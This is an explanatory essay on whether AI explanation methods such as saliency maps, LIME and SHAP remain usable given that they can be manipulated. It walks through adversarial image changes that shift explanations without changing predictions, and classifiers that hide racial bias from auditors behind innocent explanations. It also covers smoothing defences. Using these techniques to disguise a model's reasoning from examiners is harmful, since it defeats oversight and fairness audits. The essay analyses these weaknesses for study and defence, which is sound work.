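# Does the fragility of AI explanation methods under manipulation count against using them?

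## How explanation methods work, and the argument from fooling them

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns a simplified account of the model's behaviour. People use these methods when a model is too complicated to read. For example, a doctor may want to know why a program puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 15%. The research field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Researchers have found ways to fool the methods, so that a model making decisions on bad grounds comes with a harmless-looking explanation. Some critics think this is a reason to stop using the methods. Others answer that each method correctly describes one aspect of a model, and that nobody should have expected more of it.

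People have good reason to want explanations of a model's predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, describes a model that rated asthma patients as less likely than others to suffer complications. The asthma patients in the records had done well because doctors treated them aggressively, but the model did not take the treatment into account. Testing the model's accuracy on similar records would not expose this fault, because those records contain the same pattern. To find it, someone has to examine what the model's predictions depend on.

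### Why a model may be unreadable

A model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f(x)$. The input is a list of features, such as age, income, or the brightness of one pixel. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights. If there are few weights and they combine simply, as in a short scoring rule or a small decision tree, a person can follow the whole computation, and the model is called inherently interpretable. Interpretability depends on size as well as type. A linear model only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but no one can follow the computation when there are thousands of features.

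Most neural networks are far too complex for a person to understand by reading their weights. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a tiny network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. It has 941 weights by their count, and a student who read them all would still not know why their predicted grade was low.

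In post-hoc explanation, a separate procedure computes explanations after training for a model that nobody built to be readable. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model needs a simpler stand-in, which leaves things out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced one of the best-known methods in *Why Should I Trust You?*, conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. So a claim that an explanation is faithful should specify the respect in which it matches what the model computes, because it may not match in others.

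In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat a post-hoc explanation as a statistic of a function, much as an average is a statistic of a set of numbers. The method takes in the whole model, sometimes with a dataset and a particular case, and returns a short list of values. The values are a matter of mathematics, but what a person may conclude from them is a separate question, and Bordt and colleagues complain that papers proposing new methods rarely discuss it.

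### Five methods and the questions they answer

**Gradient saliency** is a method for image classifiers. Such a classifier computes a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$ (dog, boat, teapot) from an image $I$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, at the image in hand $I_0$, and displayed its size as a second picture, the saliency map:

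$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I=I_0}$$

The map shows which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most." Many readers take it to show which parts of the picture the network uses as evidence. The two can differ even for a linear classifier. If the score is $w\cdot I+b$, the derivative is $w$ for every image. A pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the score of this image, but it can still be the brightest spot on the map.

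The wider reading has some basis. Simonyan and colleagues expected salient pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without any information about where objects were. But a rough tendency for salient pixels to lie on the object is much weaker than the two being identical, and some writers still treat them as identical. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines the derivative correctly and then, in the same sentence, describes a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at".

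**LIME**, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. It requires no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. To explain the classification of an e-mail, the procedure deletes random words to make thousands of variants, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on the variants that resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the linear function $g$ that makes

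$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

as small as possible, where $D$ measures the distance between the variant $z$ and the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A cap on the number of words in $g$ keeps the result short.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The explanation of one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belong to "Atheism". The classifier was relying on e-mail headers, and an engineer who saw only the 94% accuracy would have trusted it.

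LIME produces the short weighted sum that best imitates the model on variants close to one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading this sum as the model's general rule, because a feature that matters near one input may matter little elsewhere, and vice versa. LIME also fits the sum to the model's behaviour on off-distribution inputs, such as a post with a random third of its words missing, which are unlike anything the classifier receives in use.

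**SHAP**, which stands for Shapley additive explanations, also returns an attribution, that is, a score for each feature stating its contribution to one prediction. Lundberg and Lee took the formula from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley had used it to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ have the values of the case in question and the remaining ones are unknown. With $d$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

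$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Start from the average prediction, reveal the features of the case one at a time, and write down how far each moves the prediction. Then repeat for every possible order and take the mean. The scores add up exactly to the gap between the average prediction and this one. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%: age contributes +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1.

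To compute $v(S)$, the software must fill in values for the unknown features. Common versions draw these from a reference dataset, a set of cases to compare with the one under study. They usually treat the features as independent of each other, a simplification that Lundberg and Lee acknowledge. This can again produce off-distribution inputs, such as a twenty-year-old with a retirement pension.

The choice of reference affects the scores more than most users realise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the point $(1,1)$. If the reference is $(0,0)$, changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so whichever feature is changed second gets all the credit. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature scores ½. If the reference is $(1,0)$, the first feature already equals 1 and scores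 0, while the second scores 1. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same model and prediction.

A SHAP score therefore measures how far one feature's value moved this prediction away from the average over a chosen set of cases. It does not forecast what would happen if the value changed, though readers often treat it that way. They may expect, for example, that lowering a patient's blood pressure will cut the risk by four points. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that the scores reflect associations in the model and not necessarily causes in the patient. The scores also do not forecast how the model's own prediction would change. For a linear model with independent features, the score is $\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the distance from the average. An applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, however large the weight, even though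 a pay rise would change the prediction.

**Counterfactual explanations** go at the matter from the other end. The stock example, from Wachter and colleagues, concerns an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 to whom a bank refused a loan. The explanation is that with £45,000 the bank would have made the loan. Formally, the procedure searches for the input $x'$ closest to the actual input $x$ that yields a chosen different prediction $y'$:

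$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')=y'$$

The explanation depends heavily on the distance $d$, as the law-school network shows. One student had earlier grades of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a naive distance, the smallest change that gave an average predicted grade was raising the earlier grades to 8.4, far outside the normal range. When Wachter and colleagues rescaled the distance by how much each feature varies in the data, the smallest change was to grades of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

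Bordt and colleagues consider counterfactuals one of the few kinds of explanation with a clear meaning. A counterfactual states what would have to be different for a person to get another result. It does not list everything the decision depended on, although a rejected applicant may well read it that way. When Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for the law students, some of those for black students changed the student's race, but none of those for white students did, even though the same network graded all the students and used race as an input. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

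**Partial dependence plots**, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, describe a model over a whole dataset and not at a single case. To draw one, set a feature to some value $t$ in every case of the data, leave all the other features as they are, and average the predictions. Then repeat for other values of $t$ and join the points. With $N$ cases, and $x_{C,k}$ for the other features of case $k$,

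$$\hat f_j(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f(t,\,x_{C,k})$$

The curve gives the average prediction for each setting of the feature, so it can look flat even when the feature matters. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome falls steeply with a feature $X_2$ when a third feature is negative and rises just as steeply when it is not. They trained a model on these data, and the plot for $X_2$ was nearly flat because the two trends cancel when averaged. Their remedy is to draw a separate curve for each case, which makes the rising and falling lines visible.

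The opposite mistake is also possible. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examines a feature that has no link of its own to the outcome and helps the model only by cancelling noise in another feature. This feature's partial dependence curve slopes whenever the two features are correlated. The curve describes the function correctly but would mislead a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease.

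### The argument in three steps

The case against these methods rests on experiments in manipulation, meaning deliberate changes to the input, the model or the explanation's settings, made to obtain a chosen explanation. Written out, it runs:

1. Someone can make the method give an explanation that hides what matters, while the predictions of interest stay almost the same.
2. A method of which this is true is wrong or unreliable.
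3. Nobody should use a wrong or unreliable method.

The opening claim is well supported. Sarpong and Commey treat it as established that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps with a negligible effect on the prediction. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) presents attacks on partial dependence plots, so averaging over a dataset does not prevent manipulation either. This is unsurprising, because a procedure that condenses 941 weights into three scores is bound to return the same scores for many different networks, and some of those networks will behave differently in ways that matter. The experiments also show that a person who wants such a network can find one. The underlying weakness is called fragility, meaning that the explanation changes greatly under a change that leaves the predictions of interest almost the same.

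Researchers disagree about what follows from the fact that explanation methods can be fooled. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decide by race but come with innocuous explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, their paper, concludes that methods of this type "are not reliable". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that where the stakes are high, people should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) lists the idea that such methods can be wrong among the field's misconceptions, because each method does describe some aspect of the model. Bordt and colleagues stand somewhat apart from both sides. They accept the mathematics of the methods but object that, for many of them, no one has clearly said which questions people can use the numbers to answer.

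The last step also doesn't compare the method with any alternative. A hospital that gives up a fragile explanation method may switch to a readable model, or it may keep using the same model with no explanation. The advice to stop is much better in the first case than in the second.

### Three meanings of "wrong"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "wrong", which covers at least three different complaints.

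One way an explanation can fail is *miscomputation*, where the method doesn't return the quantity it is defined to compute. Exact SHAP scores require computing $v(S)$ for every subset of the features. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. The software therefore samples some of the subsets, and its estimate can be off. But an explanation can also mislead badly when it is computed correctly. The flat curve of Goldstein and colleagues was, as far as anyone can tell, a correct average.

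That curve is an example of *misreading*, where the quantity is right but the reader draws a false conclusion from it. Bordt and colleagues compare this to the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Scientists have long misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. Statisticians still compute p-values, but they agree on the correct reading. Bordt and colleagues argue that attributions have no such agreed reading, because the various methods are all presented as showing which features are important, yet their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing.

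The remaining complaint is *instability*. The explanation gives the right quantity, and the reader may even understand it, but the quantity changes too easily to rely on. For example, adding a ripple to the model $f(x)=x$ gives $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(10000x)$. No prediction moves by more than 0.01, but the derivative, which was 1 everywhere, now swings between −99 and 101. A saliency score computed from the altered model would be exactly correct as a derivative, but useless to anyone who wanted to know how the prediction responds to a change of ordinary size.

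The three complaints should be judged differently, and the argument from fooling works only if "wrong" means the same thing in its second and third steps. Miscomputation is a software fault that more samples or a better algorithm will often fix. Misreading means the method is unfit for the question the reader had in mind, though it may be good for another. Instability is harder to judge in general because it depends on whether anyone is likely to introduce the ripple. An engineer debugging her own model has no reason to, but a lender expecting an inspection might.

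## Small changes to the input that alter the explanation but not the prediction

Someone added the ripple in $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(10000x)$, but explanations of ordinary neural networks can be unstable even when no one has tampered with the network. A change to the input that is too small to see may produce a very different explanation without changing the prediction.

A model with two features shows how this happens. Suppose a program examines tissue slides for cancer. It gives the left half of a slide a suspicion score $x_1$ and the right half a score $x_2$, and reports the higher one:

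$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

A technician scans the same slide twice. The scores for the left and right halves are (1.01, 1.00) on the first scan and (1.00, 1.01) on the second, and the difference is only noise. The output is 1.01 both times. But the gradient is (1, 0) for the first scan and (0, 1) for the second, so a saliency map would highlight only the left half of the first scan and only the right half of the second.

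Both gradients are correct. In the first scan the left half has the higher score, so a tiny rise in $x_1$ raises the output while a tiny rise in $x_2$ does nothing. In the second scan the reverse is true. But "tiny" here means less than about 0.01. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the output rises by nearly the same amount in both scans (0.10 in the first and 0.09 in the second).

### The experiments of 2017 and 2019

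In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017, published 2019) measured the effect on real image classifiers. They took 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly and computed three attributions for each: gradient saliency; integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph; and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference image and traces the differences back to the pixels.

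Ghorbani and colleagues changed the images without changing the network's weights or the predicted class. Each pixel value could change by only a limited amount, at most 8 of the usual 256 levels in the results below. They then counted how many of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the change, and also compared the rankings of all the pixels.

In their mildest test, they moved every pixel up or down at random by the full amount, without searching for a damaging change. With a change of 8 levels, the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels for all three methods. That is well above the 2% that two random sets of 1,000 pixels out of about 50,000 would share, but most of the top pixels had still changed.

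This matters even when nobody is cheating, because cameras, scanners and file compression all alter pixels slightly, though usually by less than this test did. An analyst who lists the most important pixels in one image may get a substantially different list from a second photograph of the same object. But the random noise mostly disturbed small pockets within the maps and did not substantially change their overall shape. A good deal of noise is therefore tolerable for someone who only wants to know whether the network responds to the dog or to the background, but not for someone who cares about individual pixels.

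Changes deliberately chosen by Ghorbani and colleagues altered the explanations far more. These changes could shift the whole saliency map away from the object while barely affecting the network's confidence in its answer. In one case, the network correctly classified a trailer truck before and after the change, but afterwards the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

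Influence functions, a different kind of explanation, showed the same weakness. They explain a prediction in terms of the training examples, estimating how much the network's error on that case would change if each example had counted for more in training. Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on a network that tells roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. After a deliberate change of 8 levels, only 2 of the 5 most influential training images remained in the top 5 on average, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became even more confident in its sunflower prediction. Random noise did much less harm here, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8.

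Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the person altering an image can also choose what its new map will look like, which can make the manipulation harder to notice than if the map became incoherent. They tested six methods, including gradient saliency and integrated gradients, on the VGG-16 network, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. Each time, they slightly altered an image until its map resembled that of an unrelated image. In one example, a picture of a dog was given the explanation of a picture of a cat. For another image, they produced a map that spelled out a sentence about the explanation having been manipulated.

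None of the classifications changed, and the median change in the network's full list of class probabilities was only of the order of 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks. The manipulation did not alter the model, unlike cases where someone builds a classifier to hide its use of race. So even someone who has checked that the network is genuine cannot safely infer from a map what the network responds to if the image and map come from a party with something to hide.

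### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 date from the 2010s, and many image classifiers now use another design, the vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) compared a transformer, ViT-B/16, with ResNet-18, a network of the older convolutional type, which builds up its result from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Changes to the images that were meant to preserve the predicted class and its probability strongly altered the maps from three explanation methods, especially for the transformer. Random noise of comparable strength altered the maps much less.

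Pesce and colleagues also needed less access to the model than earlier researchers did. They used only its predictions and explanations, both of which a company might give its customers, and not its weights. But their changes to the input ranged from unnoticeable to quite visible, and the stronger changes shifted the explanations more. The largest shifts therefore shouldn't count as results for invisible changes.

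The broadest recent figures come from *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 attribution methods on eight vision models and 1,000 images. Nishankar and colleagues made small changes to each image, without trying to fool the methods, and scored how much the attribution map changed. A score of 0 means the map stayed the same, and higher scores mean less stable maps. Some of the results are below. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and attention rollout traces how information passes between the patches of a transformer.

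| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | MobileViT (mixed design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.09 | not applicable |

Gradient saliency is more than three times as unstable on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, so newer networks have not solved the problem, though the MobileViT column shows that they don't always make it worse. The exact values are rough because Nishankar and colleagues tried only three changes per image and ran the benchmark once. A few images can also dominate an average. A rerun of the Grad-CAM++ method on ViT-B/16 with 100 images gave a median of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, because a handful of images had extremely high scores, up to 523. All of these models are image classifiers,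 and the numbers don't apply to language models.

A method can get a low score without being informative. Attention rollout is the most stable method in the table, but its maps are nearly flat. A method that returned the same uniform map for every image would be perfectly stable but would give no information about how the model made its predictions.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests mix up weaknesses of the explanation method with weaknesses of the network. The tests treat two images as similar if they look similar, but the network may respond to them differently. When Kiourti and colleagues added slight random noise to an image, their network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and with slightly more noise it misclassified 85%. If the prediction changes, the explanation should change too, so that change shouldn't count against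 the method.

They therefore count two images as similar only if the images are close and the network's scores for the predicted class are also close. They tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each time with one well-trained and one badly trained network. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks, whereas an older measure placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained photograph network and fourth for the badly trained one. The stricter test doesn't remove the problem, though. The network's output is exactly equal for the two scans of the slide, so the scans would pass the test, but their gradients still point in different directions.

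### Why the explanation can move while the output stands still

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the network's function. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, much as points at the same height on a hill form a contour line. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour at right angles. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient turns only as much as the surface bends.

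For the slide program, the contour for an output of 1.01 runs up the line $x_1=1.01$ to a sharp corner at (1.01, 1.01), then turns left along $x_2=1.01$. The first scan lies just before the corner and the second just after it. They are only 0.02 apart along the contour, but their gradients differ by 90 degrees.

Many neural networks are full of such corners. Their basic component, the relu, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so it has a corner at zero. The maximum of two numbers can be written as a small relu network, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$.

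To put a limit on the change, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the relu with a rounded version, the softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta u}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ gives almost the original kink, and a small $\beta$ gives a gentle bend. Now let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output, and let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, so that only its direction counts. They prove that

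$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance along the surface of equal output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface in that region, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The change in the explanation cannot exceed the curvature times the distance.

The distance in this formula is the length of the route along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. So two images may look identical and still be far enough apart, by this measure, for the bound to allow very different maps. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a high value does not show that a given network's explanations vary that much. The proof covers only the gradient, and for the other methods Dombrowski and colleagues rely on experiments.

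Ghorbani and colleagues add a second reason, the large number of pixels in an image. In a simple model they analyse, the effects of many tiny changes add up, and if the weights are spread evenly, the total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the square root is about 388, compared with about 55 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. This agrees with their finding that explanations of small images were harder to disturb.

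### Smoothing, and what a smoothed explanation describes

If the relu's sharp corners make explanations fragile, smoothing them should help. Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the relu with the softplus only when computing the explanation, and leaving the network unchanged for predictions. They found that a softplus $\beta$ of around 1 works well.

With the softplus in place of the relu, the gradient for the slide program becomes

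$$(s,\;1-s),\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)}}$$

At $\beta=1$ this gives (0.5025, 0.4975) for the first scan and (0.4975, 0.5025) for the second, so the two explanations now agree to two decimal places. The sharpest curvature of the rounded contour is about 0.71 and the scans are about 0.014 apart, so by the bound the direction of the gradient can change by no more than 0.01. Without smoothing it changed by 1.41. At $\beta=100$ the contour bends much more sharply, and the gradients are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73).

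On VGG-16, softplus smoothing recovered the original explanation map from images that Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but the researchers found this substantially harder. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but required more computation, because it runs the network on 10 to 50 noisy copies of each image, while softplus smoothing needs only one pass.

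A smoothed explanation may not describe the original model. The smoothed slide program is a different function from the real one. It returns 1.70 for both scans, while the real program returns 1.01, and (0.50, 0.50) is not the real program's gradient at either scan.

This worry has a good reply, at least for simple networks. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single layer, the smoothed gradient equals the average of the original network's gradients over noisy versions of the input. So the pair (0.50, 0.50) is true of the real program, in the sense that each half of the slide has the higher score about half the time when the two scores vary widely around their present values. The equality isn't proven for deeper networks, but the evidence is that the two kinds of map look alike.

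Smoothing over a wide neighbourhood can give readers a false impression of what decided a particular result. At $\beta=1$ the noise in the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8, while the actual gap is 0.01. On a slide with scores of 1.5 and 1.0, the left half clearly decides the result, and the right half's score could rise by almost 0.5 without any effect. The smoothed gradient still gives the right half 0.38, against 0.62 for the left. The value of $\beta$ sets how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes, so whoever publishes a smoothed map should state it.

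Experiments also suggest that greater robustness may come with lower fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, meaning that its scores for a group of pixels were the worst at predicting how much the network's output drops when neutral values replace those pixels. They ask whether robustness and fidelity trade off in general, but their data don't settle it. Replacing pixels also produces images unlike those the network was trained on, which may itself cause part of the drop. When Nishankar and colleagues applied a similar measure to their models, all the methods scored too close to zero to tell apart.

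The other option is to change the network. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) trained networks so that larger changes to the image were needed to alter their predictions. On average, the more robust networks' saliency maps resembled the image more closely and looked clearer to people. Etmann and colleagues caution against equating this resemblance with interpretability, and they note that every known defence of this kind reduces accuracy somewhat. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) similarly describes training a classifier so that its attributions move with the object when someone shifts or turns the image. According to the paper, most earlier work left the classifier unchanged, and so could at best tidy up the explanation without correcting what the classifier relies on.

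### A correct map and a doctor who acts on it

Ghorbani and colleagues distinguish between the interpretations, which are vulnerable, and the interpretation methods, which their experiments do not break. They did not conclude that anyone should stop using the methods. Saliency measures how sensitive the network is to very small changes at a particular input. The manipulation changes that input, and the new map correctly shows the sensitivity at the new one, so a large difference between the maps reflects a real difference in the network's sensitivity at the two images. This is an early form of the partial-description reply, the view that each method correctly describes one aspect of a model.

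This is right as a claim about computation, and the slide program confirms it. But their own introduction describes a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, and the distinction is less comforting for her. The map for the first scan points her to the left half of the tissue and the map for the second points her to the right half, though the tissue did not change between scans. She wants to know where the evidence of cancer is, and the answer cannot depend on which of two indistinguishable scans the technician happened to save.

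So the gradient is the wrong quantity for her purpose, even when nobody has altered the image. The map is computed correctly, and its instability shows that it is being misread. The two halves are almost equally suspicious, but a raw saliency map shows only one of them. The smoothed map is more useful to her here because it marks both halves as worth examining, although it doesn't match the program's gradient at either scan.

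An engineer improving the program, by contrast, may want to know exactly where a tiny change in one score stops affecting the output, and the raw gradient is the right tool for that. When the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), she learns that the program ignores the second-highest score, which she may well consider a design fault.

The doctor can partly protect herself by having the software compute the map for several copies of the scan, each with a little noise added. If the highlighted region moves from copy to copy, she shouldn't use the map to choose a biopsy site. Agreement among the copies is less conclusive, because a deliberate change to the scan may affect all their maps in the same way. Even a perfectly stable map shows only what the network responds to, which may be a stain or a label on the slide rather than the tumour.

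## Biased models whose explanations look innocent

Someone who controls a model can manipulate its explanations without altering the inputs being explained, by changing how the model behaves on inputs that no customer will ever submit. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because they compute their scores mostly from such inputs.

An examiner might use one of these methods to find out why a lender's model turned down an applicant. The software runs the model on altered copies of the applicant's data, which may list 2.4 previous loans, or thirty years of work history at age nineteen. If race determines the outcome for real applicants but has no effect for the copies, the attributions will suggest that race makes no difference.

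LIME's formula includes the model $f$ only through $f(z)$, its outputs on the variants, so two models that agree on the variants get the same explanation even if they disagree about every real person. SHAP is tied more firmly to the real case, because its scores must add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. But each feature's share of that total still depends on the model's outputs for artificial cases.

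LIME-style copies of real records are often easy to tell from the originals. When Slack and colleagues plotted real criminal records together with such copies, the two were distributed very differently. The biased model depends on this difference to hide its bias. In versions of the experiment where the copies were too hard to tell from real records, both LIME and SHAP ranked race as the most important feature.

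### Three datasets and one defendant

Slack and colleagues used three datasets. COMPAS contains the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores for their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes American communities, and German Credit describes loan applicants. For each dataset, they took a classifier that based its decisions on a single sensitive feature and disguised it by making its outputs on artificial cases depend on a harmless feature. The harmless feature was a made-up one unrelated to race for COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and the size of the loan payments relative to income for German Credit.

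For one COMPAS defendant, LIME initially gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature 0, which is correct for a classifier that uses only race. After the classifier was disguised, LIME gave race 0 and an irrelevant feature 0.42. A reader of the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that race played any part.

The table gives the results for the cases held back for testing. SHAP appears twice because the researchers also tried a disguise based on two irrelevant features.

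| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of dataset | 6,172 defendants | 1,994 communities | 1,000 applicants |
| Sensitive feature | race | share of white residents | gender |
| LIME misled | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP misled, one harmless feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP misled, two irrelevant features | 67% | 71% | no test |
| Predictions unchanged when hiding from LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
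| Predictions unchanged when hiding from SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

"Misled" here means that the sensitive feature no longer ranked first. With two irrelevant features, it still ranked first in SHAP's explanations in about three cases in ten. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the scores must add up, which tends to spread the credit over several features when none stands out. Even where the disguise worked against SHAP, the sensitive feature could still receive some credit. In the one SHAP explanation that they print, race's score shrinks considerably but does not vanish.

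The last row matters most for the argument from fooling, whose first premise is that the predictions of interest stay almost the same. Hiding from LIME changed none of the predictions on the held-out cases, but hiding from SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of them, which summaries of the paper tend to leave out. The made-up feature works like a coin toss, so it agrees with the race-based decision about half the time. If a quarter of the predictions for communities changed, then roughly half of the real communities must have been mistaken for artificial ones and judged by the made-up feature. A lender who did this to its customers would lose money on bad loans.

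When Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the SHAP experiments in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, however, 83% to 99% of the predictions survived, including at least 97% on Communities and Crime. So the 75% probably reflects one implementation more than a limit on what is possible.

Adjusting the settings doesn't help an examiner detect the bias either. The disguise worked equally well over a wide range of LIME's neighbourhood widths, and with 5 or 15 groups in SHAP's reference dataset instead of the expected 10. Changing the method helped more, since classifiers disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP. The biases in these experiments were also crude. Anyone could detect a classifier that decides by race alone by comparing its decisions for black and white defendants, without using an explanation method.

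### Slopes that the data leave open

A gradient can also be disguised this way, even though the software computes it at the real input and needs no artificial copies. It describes how the model's output would change if the input moved a little in each direction, and most of those directions lead to inputs that never occur.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves this as a theorem. Fixing a model's output on all realistic inputs also fixes how steeply the output changes from one realistic input to another, but not how steeply it changes as inputs move away from the data. The data are like a footpath across a hillside, with the model's output as the height. Fixing the height of every point on the path also fixes the slope along it, but the ground on either side can still rise or fall at any steepness.

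How much freedom this gives depends on how thin the region of real data is. An image has one feature per pixel, but real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Let $D$ be the number of features and $d$ the number of independent directions in which real cases vary. For any classifier and any chosen target explanation, Anders and colleagues prove that there is another classifier with identical outputs on the data and a gradient $h$ close to the target $h^t$:

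$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i-h^t_i\right)^2\;\le\;\frac{d}{D}$$

Given the free slopes, the bound follows from scaling all slopes to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The squared error is then at most 1 in each of the $d$ directions within the data and 0 in all the others, so its average over all $D$ directions is at most $d/D$. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 15 ways, the error would be at most 0.02. For a loan model with ten loosely related features, $d$ is about as large as $D$, so the bound is close to the largest possible error and guarantees almost nothing.

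The theorem covers the gradient and two closely related methods, and it assumes that the data lie in such a thin region. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite it as proof that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. Anders and colleagues proved much less than that, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the second half of their paper, which offers a repair.

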